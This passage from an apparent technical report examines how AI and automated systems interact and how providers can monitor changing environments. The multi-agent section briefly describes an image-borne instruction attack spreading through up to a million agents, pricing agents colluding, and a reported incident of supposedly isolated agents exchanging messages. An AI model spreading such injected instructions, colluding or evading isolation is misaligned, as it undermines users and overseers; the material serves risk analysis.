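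### Disturbances that grow along a chain

Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates a car to keep it at a set distance from the one in front. It is an automated controller rather than a model that has learned from data, but many cars now use it in traffic together, so it is a good case for studying chains of interacting systems. When one car slows briefly, each car behind it may slow a little more than the one ahead. Engineers call a line of cars *string stable* if such a disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line and *string unstable* if it grows. In an unstable line, a tap on the brakes can grow into a traffic jam with no visible cause.

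Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car with its cruise control on followed a lead car through planned changes of speed, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, while satellite receivers recorded where both cars were and how fast they were going. The manufacturers' code was secret, so the team fitted a standard model of car-following to each car's behaviour:

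acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − *η* − *t*ₕ × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car in front − own speed).

Here *η* is the gap the car would keep at a standstill, and *t*ₕ is its target following time in seconds. *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it corrects a difference in speed. The full model adds a delay of up to a second before the sensors register what the car in front has done.

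If the delay is zero, the model damps every disturbance only when

*k*₁*t*ₕ² + 2*k*₂*t*ₕ ≥ 2,

and a delay makes this harder to achieve. The team fitted each of the seven cars at its shortest and longest following distance. All fourteen sets of values fall well short of 2, with results between 0.30 and 0.89. Gunter and colleagues, whose own analysis included the delay, likewise found every car string unstable at both distances.

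In a road test of the result, seven cars of one model followed a lead car at 50 mph, each at its shortest following distance. When the lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh follower dropped below 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The dip had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. At that rate, the first follower would have slowed by only about 1.4 mph more than the leader, which few test drivers would have thought remarkable.

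Gunter and colleagues had also simulated this manoeuvre with the model they had fitted to the same car, and the last simulated car slowed only to just under 34 mph. The fitted model therefore underestimated the problem, at least for this car. For most of the other models, simulated disturbances also grew more slowly at the longest following distance.

The study did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also cause such jams, and the researchers say that cruise control might still turn out to be better. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, although it still damped some disturbances in simulated lines of moderate length. All these cars are now old, and newer controllers may behave differently.

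The bookseller problem required two firms, but every follower in the road test was the same product, so its manufacturer could have found the fault alone by testing eight cars in a line instead of two. A provider that expects customers to connect several copies of its system can likewise test connected copies together before release.

Text can also lose accuracy as it passes through a chain of rewrites. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 100 articles and ten factual questions about each. The language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, it tried to answer the original questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

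That is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step, which somebody who tested a single rewrite might have considered acceptable. Unlike in the traffic case, later rewrites did not have to magnify earlier errors for the losses to add up, because no later step could restore a fact once it had dropped out. Part of the fall may also be due to GPT-3.5 having more trouble reading the jokier versions. Current models would probably preserve more than GPT-3.5, which is old, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to today's systems.

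### One system altering the data another learns from

Acting on an accurate prediction can make later records misleading. Suppose 100 intensive-care patients have a certain pattern of blood results, and 40 of them would normally die. A hospital introduces a program that recognises the pattern as a warning of kidney failure. Doctors treat these patients early, and only 15 die. The hospital's records now show a 15% death rate for patients with the pattern.

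Another company then uses these records to train a program that predicts death. The program learns the 15% figure and tests well, because the test records come from the same hospital and reflect the same early treatment. The figure is correct as long as the kidney program keeps running and doctors keep following it. But if the hospital switches the kidney program off, or the company sells its product to a hospital that never had one, the true risk is 40% and the new program still predicts 15%. Even at the original hospital, a doctor who sees a low predicted risk may decide that the patient does not need the early treatment that made the risk low.

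Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how large such effects could be. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes their study, in which researchers from the university took part. It used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and simulated what would happen if staff acted on the programs' predictions. The researchers set the programs to a sensitivity of 90% and considered three situations:

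- A hospital uses a program that predicts death, then retrains it once on records that its own predictions have affected. The retrained program lost between 9% and 39% of specificity.
- A hospital already uses a program that predicts acute kidney injury, and someone then trains a program to predict death. The new program lost between 8% and 15%.
- A hospital introduces both programs at the same time. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%.

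Because sensitivity stayed fixed, the damage in the first two situations was an increase in false alarms. If specificity fell from 80% to 65%, for example, a program would raise 350 false alarms for every 1,000 patients who were not going to die, up from 200. Staff who receive that many alarms may start to ignore them.

The first result is a problem for providers, because they usually retrain a program when its performance slips. Retraining helped slowly in the Boston records that Nestor and colleagues studied, but it did harm in this simulation because the new records were misleading, and adding more of them would not have fixed that. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that worked in every situation. They suggest that hospitals may have to record which patients a model's predictions have influenced, so that developers can treat those records separately.

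The extent of this effect on real wards is uncertain. It depends on how often staff follow a recommendation and how well the resulting treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. If doctors ignore a program, it does not alter the records. The study also covered only programs that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. The university's claim that, when two models run together, using one set of predictions "renders the other obsolete" is too strong, because the loss was as low as 1% in some simulated cases.

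### Competition for a shared resource

AI systems can compete for people's time as well as for memory and network capacity. A radiology *triage tool* examines each scan as it arrives and moves it up the radiologist's reading list if it finds signs of an urgent condition. The FDA has cleared more than 87 such tools, most of which look for a single condition. These tools reorder the list but don't make the radiologist read faster, so any time saved for one patient is added to the waits of others.

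*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) analysed a single tool with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treating radiologists as servers and scans as customers. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by the FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, extended the approach to several tools on one list. Its main example uses brain scans and covers three emergencies: a blocked large artery, a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain). One tool looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding, but none looks for subarachnoid bleeding, which is also urgent.

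The waiting times follow from a few quantities. Let *S* be the average reading time, *ρ* the share of the time that a single radiologist is busy, and *ρ*₊ the share spent on scans that a tool has flagged. Suppose the radiologist always finishes the current scan before starting the next, reading times vary randomly around the same average for every condition, and all flagged scans have equal priority. The average wait is then

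- *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*) for every scan if there are no tools;
- *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*₊) for a flagged scan;
- *ρS* / [(1 − *ρ*₊)(1 − *ρ*)] for a scan that no tool has flagged.

The study sets *S* at 30 minutes and uses *ρ* = 0.8 for a moderately busy clinic. For accuracy, it takes the averages of 12 FDA-cleared tools for blocked arteries and 12 for bleeding in the skull, all of them above 91% for both sensitivity and specificity. With the study's figures for how common each condition is, the two tools together flag about 23% of scans. The formulas then give these average waits in minutes, with missed cases and false alarms included:

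| Tools in use | Blocked artery | Subdural bleeding | Subarachnoid bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Blocked-artery tool only | 33 | 126 | 126 |
| Subdural tool only | 139 | 35 | 132 |
| Both | 38 | 37 | 139 |

The two targeted groups each gain more than 80 minutes, and the patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait about 19 minutes longer. One tool alone would delay these patients by about 6 minutes and the other by about 12, so only the last minute or two comes from the combination. Neither provider has much reason to measure the effect on these patients. A provider that studied the condition its own tool detects would correctly report a large benefit. Mastrianni and colleagues make the same point about evaluations that cover only the targeted patients.

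The delay also depends heavily on workload. If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time instead of 80%, the same formulas give an average wait of 270 minutes instead of 120, and subarachnoid bleeding has an extra wait of about 51 minutes on top of that. A trial of two tools in a quiet department would therefore be a poor guide to the delay in a crowded one.

False alarms also cause delays, because every healthy patient whom a tool flags goes ahead of someone it has not flagged. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated the blocked-artery tool on its own and varied how readily it flagged scans. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, those with subdural bleeding waited at most about 15 minutes longer. When the tool flagged more scans than that, patients with blocked arteries benefited less, and the delay for those with subdural bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.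 A scanner update that raised the tool's scores, as the mammography upgrade in Scotland did for another tool, could have the same effect and delay patients whose scans the tool had never examined.

There is no universal standard for how hospitals order flagged scans. They can treat them all alike or always put a suspected blocked artery before a suspected bleed. In the simulations, ranking the conditions this way helped patients with blocked arteries slightly more than treating all scans alike did, and patients with subdural bleeding slightly less. It made almost no difference to patients with subarachnoid bleeding because they were mostly at the back of the list under either rule.

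No one has yet confirmed these results in a clinic. That would require identifying every patient's condition and recording when each scan joined the list and when someone opened it. The researchers' earlier model of a single tool agreed with real clinical data, which gives the method some support. They modeled a single radiologist to find the largest gains and delays that might occur.

The subarachnoid result depends on the simulation's assumption that the bleeding tool flags subarachnoid bleeding only by mistake, as often as it flags a healthy brain. But the 12 cleared products behind the tool's accuracy figures look for bleeding inside the skull in general, and their published summaries do not separate the types. A real product might well detect many subarachnoid cases, which would then also move up the list. The problem would remain for any urgent condition that no tool on the list can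 detect.

### Agents built on language models

An AI *agent* is a program that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, such as searching for information, writing files and sending messages. Most new agents run on large language models. These agents can take part in all the mechanisms above, and they are harder to analyse because they can send one another almost anything.

Hammond and colleagues sort the possible failures by the goals people gave the agents. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two agents managing one hospital stockroom both order the same drug. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for instance when each tries to get the last available appointment for its own user. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as pricing agents keeping prices high when they should be competing.

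They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely:

- some agents have information that others lack;
- small changes in how agents are connected alter the behaviour of the whole group;
- training and commercial selection favour undesirable behaviour;
- agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops;
- agents cannot make credible promises;
- a group develops abilities or goals that no member has;
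- connections between agents open new routes for attack.

The report, published in February 2025, classifies what could go wrong, drawing on theory, experiments and past events. It does not estimate how often these problems happen, and it describes groups of advanced agents as relatively rare at the time.

One experiment suggests that the choice of model can change how a whole group of agents behaves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents repeatedly play a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each is tempted not to. Later generations of agents could inherit the strategies that had earned the most. Groups running on a Claude model cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Groups running on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The ranking means little today, because the experiment had only five runs per model and the versions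 are now well out of date. The difference between groups is more relevant to a provider, because replacing the model inside an agent might change how the agent behaves towards others, even if the new model does better on every individual test.

Deliberate attacks can also spread between agents. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that one manipulated image could carry instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. A person who checks the network once an hour could miss the whole process.

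Agents that never exchange a message can still fail together. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, so one weakness or update would affect them all. This undermines the common safeguard of using one program to check another. If a hospital buys a second program from another company to check its first, and both run on the same model, the second may approve the errors it was bought to catch.

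Providers may also be wrong about which agents can communicate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A provider that lists two systems as separate therefore needs evidence that they are. It can look for storage, accounts or network services that both can reach, and try to pass a harmless file from one to the other. It also needs to repeat these checks when the technical environment changes, since a new shared folder may be enough to connect the systems.

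## Choosing what to monitor in an environment that keeps changing

No provider can watch every device, program and agent that might affect its system, so it has to choose what to monitor and revise that choice as things change. One workable procedure is to list the components and draw the data and control paths between them. The provider then asks what a wrong, late, missing or repeated message would do on each path, ranks the paths, and records what the monitoring will leave out and why.

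### Listing the components and drawing the paths

For the pneumonia program in the earlier example, the list would start with the X-ray machine, the image archive, the records system that supplies the patient's age, the server, the doctor's screen and any second AI program. The technical file that the AI Act requires should already name most of these.

The paths take more work to map. A *data path* carries information, such as an image going from the machine through the archive to the program. A *control path* lets a person or a program decide what another component does. For instance, an archive may have a routing rule that determines which images go to which program. Few people would list that rule as a component, but if someone at the hospital edits it, the pneumonia program may start receiving X-rays of children or stop receiving X-rays from one ward. A good way to find such paths is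 to follow one patient's images through a working hospital and ask at each stop who can change what happens next. The map also needs indirect links, such as two programs that share a server or take up the same doctor's time.

In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) mapped the software used for adaptive radiotherapy at Massachusetts General Hospital. In this kind of radiotherapy, staff scan the patient at the start of a session and make a new treatment plan on the spot. The hospital uses a highly automated system called Ethos, whose workflow other studies describe as driven by AI. Before the first session, staff ordered a scan in the hospital's own software, outlined the treatment area in a second program, entered the prescription in a third, and moved the scan and outlines through a fourth into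 Ethos. Further programs then checked the radiation dose. Three companies and the hospital itself made all this software. Several earlier hazard analyses of Ethos covered hospitals whose records system came from the same manufacturer as Ethos, but the team knew of none for its own combination of software.

### Asking what could go wrong on each path

Foote's team used *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method for finding hazards that looks at how the parts of a system control one another. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

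1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, may give it when it does harm, may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long.

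The method suits interaction effects because it does not assume that something has to break. Leveson and Thomas describe a problem that a search for faulty components would have missed. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, they were moving with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

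Much the same questions work for data messages, with repetition in place of duration. For three of the pneumonia program's paths, the answers might be:

| Path | Wrong | Late | Missing | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine to program, through the archive | Sharper images shift the scores and the program misses cases | The doctor reads the image before the result arrives | The program never examines the patient | One patient counts twice in the provider's figures |
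| Records system to program (age) | The program judges a child as an adult | The program falls back on a default age | The program falls back on a default age | No effect |
| Program to doctor's screen | The result appears under another patient's name | The doctor has already signed the report | The doctor assumes that the program found nothing | The doctor takes the copy for a second finding |

The table suggests that the doctor's screen should distinguish missing results from negative ones, and that the provider should count both. The sharper images in the first row are the hardest problem to notice because everyone at the hospital would see a good picture and a result that arrived on time.

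In the real case, four physicists, a trainee physicist and two treatment planners met for an hour a month over a year, and each worked several hours between meetings. Foote and colleagues list 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. The team judged that existing checks would catch 257 of them, might catch 144 and would probably miss 95. It then looked for remedies for the last two groups, 239 in all.

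One of the hardest problems to detect was a missing message between two companies' products. A therapist had to copy information about the patient's position from the records system into Ethos, and might forget or not know where to enter it. Many of the other problems came from transfers between systems and the manual steps they required. The most common causes were accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and lack of training (15.9%). A provider that maps only machines would miss most of these causes.

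The findings depend on the judgement of the people who took part, and the team accepts that another group might have produced a different list. The team reports that no unsafe action missing from the list has occurred in more than 600 treatment sessions. This is weaker evidence that the list is complete than it would otherwise be, because the team kept revising the analysis during the first year of treatments. Another group, which analysed Ethos with an older method, found several failures after a year of use that it had not anticipated.

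Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. Leveson developed STPA, so this claim needs independent support. Foote and colleagues cite a radiotherapy comparison that concluded, more modestly, that the two approaches should not be expected to give the same results.

None of the twelve recurring causes in the Ethos analysis is a software update, so a provider that wants to monitor a changing environment has to ask about updates itself. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, lists prompts for STPA's fourth step that help with this, including "changes over time", delayed feedback, conflicting control actions and missing communication with another controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also recommends STPA for systems already in use, where it can identify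 causes that still need attention.

Foote and colleagues advise every hospital to do its own analysis, because systems and how staff work differ between hospitals. A provider with hundreds of customers can hardly take part in every analysis. It could do one general analysis and ask each hospital where its own setup differs.

### Why nobody can test every configuration

Suppose a system depends on ten components and each has four versions in use. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible configurations. Testing them all at one per minute, day and night, would take about two years.

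Many interaction effects need only two components, however, and there are far fewer pairs to test. Ten components make 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of versions, so there are 720 pairs of versions. Each test runs all ten components at once, so it covers 45 of these. A *covering array* is a list of test configurations that includes every pair of versions at least once.

Three components with two versions each show the idea. They have eight configurations, but these four tests cover every pair:

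| Test | X-ray machine | Archive | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of old and new.

For the ten components, 28 tests are enough. A standard table of 16 tests covers every pair of versions among five components with four versions each. In those tests, the other five components can be given the same version numbers as the first five, so component 6 matches component 1, component 7 matches component 2, and so on. This misses only the pairs in which a component and its match have different version numbers. Twelve more tests cover those pairs, one for each way of giving the first five components one version number and the last five a different one. Another arrangement might need fewer than 28 tests, but at least 16 are necessary because any two components have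 16 combinations of versions and each test covers only one.

Keeping the array up to date also takes few additional tests. A fifth version of one component adds 262,144 configurations but only 36 new pairs, and four more tests cover those.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when particular versions of three components run together. No test in the small table has the new version of every component, but a hospital that installs updates promptly will run that combination. The ten components have 7,680 three-way combinations of versions, and 28 tests can cover at most 3,360 of them, or 44%. Covering them all would take at least 64 tests. How much this matters depends on how often real faults involve three or more components, and a provider's own incident records are probably its best guide. Leveson and Thomas warn against relying on pairs for complex systems, arguing that examining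 interactions two at a time works only if the results can be combined into an accurate picture of the whole.

A test can also include the right versions and still miss the fault. The insulin pump's battery ran down only after hours of repeated app crashes, so a ten-minute check of the same app, phone and pump might have missed the problem. A test of the Scottish screening program would have needed images from scanners running version 1.8, with enough cancers among them to judge the result.

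### Ranking the paths

Hospitals often rank risks with *failure modes and effects analysis*, which scores each possible failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies this method to a medical AI system. A network failure scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, because it is fairly common but everyone notices it. Improper input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and a model that handles variation poorly scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.

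The detection score has a large effect on the product. The Scottish upgrade would count as a case of improper input, but the images looked fine to the people who read them. A detection score of 10 instead of 3 would raise the product from 30 to 100.

The criteria for choosing what to monitor are slightly different when the environment keeps changing. They are how severe a failure on the path would be, how many sites have the component, how often it changes, and whether the provider can see it change. The table applies these criteria to the pneumonia program at 100 hospitals, using invented figures. "Unseen updates" is the number of installations each year that the provider does not hear about, and the score is that number multiplied by severity.

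| Component | Severity (1–5) | Hospitals | Updates a year | Share the provider hears of | Unseen updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine software | 5 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 180 | 900 |
| Image archive | 3 | 100 | 4 | 50% | 200 | 600 |
| Second AI program | 3 | 20 | 6 | 0% | 120 | 360 |
| Doctor's screen | 4 | 100 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| Program's own server | 3 | 100 | 12 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

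The server scores zero because the provider hears of every update and can test it first. Its updates may still do harm, so it belongs on the testing schedule even though it comes last for monitoring. The order also depends on judgement. If the provider raised the archive's severity from 3 to 5, the archive would overtake the X-ray machine. A sensible provider would therefore treat the first two as equally urgent.

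Without such a ranking, a provider will tend to monitor whatever it has data on. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops called this the streetlight effect. Here the provider would put the server first, because it has the server's complete records, and the X-ray machine second from last, although the machine has the highest score.

### What a provider can leave out

The AI Act's proportionality rule and its words "where relevant" allow a provider to leave things out of its monitoring, but the provider should be able to justify each omission.

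A provider has good reason to leave out a component that has no path to its system and shares nothing with it, one whose failure could not change an output or a decision, or one that somebody else already monitors well enough, such as the hospital's power supply. Cost can also be a reason to leave components out. A small firm whose software sorts job applications can reasonably monitor fewer components than the maker of a system that plans radiotherapy.

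Some other reasons for not monitoring a component are weak. A component's lack of known problems means little if nobody has looked for them. A supplier's refusal to share information makes its component harder to monitor, but it also makes the component more important under the ranking above, and the provider can still measure results at the sites that use it. The second AI program in the table should stay on the list whatever its score, because the Act explicitly mentions other AI systems.

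There is real disagreement about how far the boundary should extend. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) argue for a wide one in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The manufacturer had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. Since the 1960s, aviation has had dedicated audits of how components work together, on the principle that faults of a whole system need tests of the whole system. AI evaluation has few such audits. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

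Their own review also shows that the wide approach has been little tried in AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that treat integration as central. Nearly two-thirds of these propose or describe a method without applying an existing one, so they offer little evidence that such audits catch more faults.

One reason to draw the boundary narrowly is that the aim is to remove hazards, not just describe them. Leveson and Thomas therefore recommend including the parts over which a system's designers have some control. Another reason is that staff have limited time. If a provider tracks 50 independent measures and each raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks, at least one will do so in about 40% of weeks. Staff who investigate these alarms will have less time for the X-ray machine. Workshop participants told the NIST team that cost and a shortage of qualified people already limit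 what organisations monitor.

"Some control" can include control over how the system responds to another company's device. Kheiron could not stop Hologic from updating its scanners, but it could set a separate threshold for each version, and a provider can also program its system to reject or flag images from a version it has not tested. On that reading, the scanner falls inside even a fairly narrow boundary. The best compromise is probably to draw the map widely, which takes little effort, and to monitor only the highest-ranked paths continuously. One or two measures of final results, such as the share of patients flagged at each site, can then give some warning of problems elsewhere.

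Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to document what they exclude. A useful entry lists the component, the reason, the date, who decided and what would reopen the decision. For example, a provider might leave out the hospital's dictation software because it receives nothing from the pneumonia program, and reconsider if the hospital starts inserting the program's results into dictated reports.

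### A baseline that keeps moving

A provider needs a *baseline*, a record of how the system behaved before, to recognise a change. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines as a gap in current practice, and one workshop participant asked whether anyone had established them. Providers can struggle to find a quiet period for recording a baseline in a busy technical environment.

If ten components each receive two updates a year, something changes every 365 / 20 ≈ 18 days on average. Suppose the changes fall at random. The chance that a four-week baseline passes without any is then

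*P* = e^(−28 / 18.25) ≈ 0.22.

The provider would be averaging over at least two configurations more than three-quarters of the time. A clean comparison of the four weeks before and the four weeks after one component's update requires the other nine components to stay unchanged for all 56 days, which has about a 6% chance of happening.

Updates do not fall at random. If they were evenly spaced, 18 days apart, every four-week baseline would include at least one. If a hospital instead installed all ten updates together on two days a year, and those days fell at random, the chance of a baseline with no updates would rise to about 86%. But if the program's results then changed, the provider would have to work out which of the ten updates was responsible.

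A shorter baseline is undisturbed more often, about 68% of the time for a single week, but it contains less data. A service the size of the Scottish one screens about 360 women a week. With a recall rate of 10%, chance alone would move the rate measured over one week by up to about 3 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.6 points for the rate measured over four weeks.

Ranking also helps here, because if the provider can show that only three of the ten components plausibly affect the output, only those three need to stay unchanged. The chance of four weeks without an update to any of them is 63%, compared with 22% for all ten. But if the ranking is wrong, an update to a dismissed component would affect the baseline without the provider noticing.

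Having many sites also helps, provided they update at different times. If 50 hospitals had independent schedules, about 11 of them would have gone four weeks without a change at any given moment, and the provider could compare the other hospitals with those 11. This comparison doesn't work for components that change everywhere at once, such as a language model that a supplier hosts and all the sites use remotely.

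AI agents make the problem worse because both they and their surroundings can change. Rao and colleagues also quote a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, and another that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. The NIST study gives no figures for how fast components change, but a provider can count the updates its own sites installed last year to see whether a four-week baseline is realistic.

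### Ways of keeping up with changes

Providers have several ways to learn about changes, or to limit them, and most will need more than one.

A contract can require a supplier to announce changes in advance. This gives the provider time to test, but the provider needs enough bargaining power to get such a term and someone to read the notices. It also depends on the supplier knowing what matters. A scanner manufacturer, for example, would announce a new software version to hospitals but may not know which AI programs receive the images. The notice also usually gives the release date, but each hospital chooses when to install the update. Some suppliers give no notice at all. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. This disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse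 was an online form.

Automatic version discovery avoids relying on the supplier. In Scotland, the header of every image contained the scanner's software version, and a program that reads headers could have raised an alert on the first image from version 1.8. Such a program costs little to run once the provider has built it. However, it works only for components that report their version accurately, and an archive may remove or rewrite the header before the image reaches the program. It also misses changes that do not affect the version number, such as a technician adjusting an image setting. Participants in the NIST workshops noted that no web standard exists for discovering which sites use AI or which models they run.

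A *bill of materials* is an inventory of the components inside a product, with their versions. It helps most when somebody reports a fault in a shared component, because the provider can look up which of its sites use that component. But it describes the product only as it was when the inventory was compiled, so keeping it current takes regular work. It also usually omits the components' settings. One workshop participant asked how to keep documentation up to date for fast-changing systems, and the NIST team reported no answer.

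*Pinning* a version means refusing updates until the provider has tested them, and it is the only measure here that keeps the baseline unchanged. The FDA recommends a form of pinning when it advises users of diabetes devices to hold back phone updates. Pinning delays security fixes, and it works only while the supplier supports the old version. After that, the provider may have to install several updates at once. A provider can also pin only what it controls, such as a software library on its own server, but not the scanner in a hospital.

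A provider can publish a list of supported configurations for components it does not control and ask customers to stay within it. This leaves fewer combinations to test, though the provider still has to test each new version. With twenty updates a year and four tests for each, as in the covering array, it would run 80 tests a year. The list fails when a hospital moves to an unsupported version anyway, perhaps because an engineer from the scanner company installed it during routine maintenance. If the list exists only in the manual, it may then protect the provider in a dispute more than it protects patients. It works better if the system itself checks the version and warns the user.

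The last measure is to define events that trigger a review, such as a new version, a new site, a supplier's notice or a sudden shift in results. Workshop participants asked whether events or the calendar should determine when to monitor, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. Some changes produce no event that the provider can see, so a fixed review every few months is also useful. Events can also trigger too many reviews. If ten components are each updated twice a year at 100 hospitals, there are 2,000 installations a year. But if the hospitals install the same versions, there are only 20 new versions, and the provider can review each one thoroughly when it first appears and check later installations briefly.

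All six measures track what the provider's system depends on, and are less useful for finding out who depends on the system. A hospital analyst might build a staffing report from the pneumonia program's scores, or another company might use them to train its own product, without telling the provider. If the provider then recalibrates its scores, it cannot warn these users, and their results will change for no reason they can see. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found the same problem with large general-purpose models, whose developers often do not know how customers use them unless the customers monitor that use and share the information. A provider can require every program that reads its output to identify itself, which reveals direct users. This is somewhat less convenient, and it does not reveal anyone who works from an exported copy.

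### When an altered system still counts as the one assessed

After enough changes, a provider's original test results may no longer hold for the system in use. This can be true even if the provider did not write the software that changed. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, for example, a change of operating system may make a high-risk system count as new.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a test for whether an AI system remains the same over time, and whether two copies at different sites are the same system at a given moment. The test compares what the system is for, its *trustworthiness profile* and its *trustworthiness level*. The profile is the set of requirements the system has to meet, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, with a way of measuring each. The level combines those measurements at a given time. In both cases, the system is the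 same if all three match.

He illustrates this with an imagined program that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system. Under Ferrario's test, it probably would not be, because the new rules and explanations change the profile, unless the provider had planned for such changes in its original assessment.

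In the Scottish case, Mia's code, purpose and requirements did not change, but its recall rate jumped after the scanner upgrade. If recall rate is part of the level, then by this test the system that Kheiron had calibrated no longer existed at those screening units, although Kheiron had altered nothing. This view is useful for monitoring because it ties test results to a configuration. A test at one hospital applies to another only if the system performs at the same level there, which the provider has to check.

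Taken literally, the test is too strict, because measured performance never stays exactly the same. Ferrario therefore suggests dividing the level into bands and reconsidering the assessment only when the system moves to another band. If the pneumonia program's top band covered 85 to 90 cases found in every 100, a fall from 88 to 86 would not be a reason to reconsider the assessment, but a fall to 79 would.

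The combined level is the weakest part of the proposal. A program that became faster but missed more pneumonias could stay in the same band if the formula gave enough weight to speed. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the designer and the setting, and asks providers to declare and justify them. A provider could avoid most of the problem by setting separate limits for the measures that affect safety, so that gains on other measures could not offset a breach. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario does not present it as a validated procedure.

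Ferrario considers it unrealistic to expect a provider to foresee every permissible change, especially for generative AI. In his audit checklist, he therefore asks providers to state the system's assumptions about its environment, including its sensors, and to record version and configuration identifiers. A finding that two systems are the same should include which evidence carries over, how long the finding is valid and what would trigger a new check. If Kheiron's calibration had been declared valid only for version 1.7 of the scanner software, it would have lapsed at each unit on the day of the upgrade, before anyone had counted any extra recalls.

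## Collecting data from deployers and suppliers

Kheiron could have treated its calibration as lapsed on the day of the upgrade only if someone had told the company about the upgrade. A provider usually knows what its own program produced, the hospital knows what happened at the site, and the scanner manufacturer knows what its update changed. Someone has to combine this information to find an interaction effect.

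The table shows who usually holds each kind of data, but arrangements differ. For example, a provider whose program runs on a hospital's own computers may not even see the scores.

| Data | Usual holder | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, errors and AI version | Provider if it hosts the program, otherwise the deployer | Whether the output has changed |
| Decision threshold in use | Whoever last set it | Whether a new setting caused the change |
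| Versions of connected devices and software | Deployer, or the device maker's engineers | Which sites changed, and when |
| What an update altered | Device or software maker | Why the input looks different |
| What staff did with the output | Deployer | Whether the change affected anyone |
| Ground truth (the later-confirmed correct answer) | Deployer or a disease registry | Whether the output was right |
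| Changes to a hosted language model | Model supplier | Why an agent behaves differently on the same task |

Participants in NIST's workshops complained of this division, which one of them called "information asymmetry in monitoring". Some said they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Rao and colleagues also name fragmented logging as the one barrier specific to operational monitoring. When the parts of a system run on separate computers, each part keeps its own log, and someone has to gather and match the logs. When staff put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts, they leave no log that their employer can read. The NIST study gives no figures for how often these problems cause an investigation to fail.

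### A minimum record for each output

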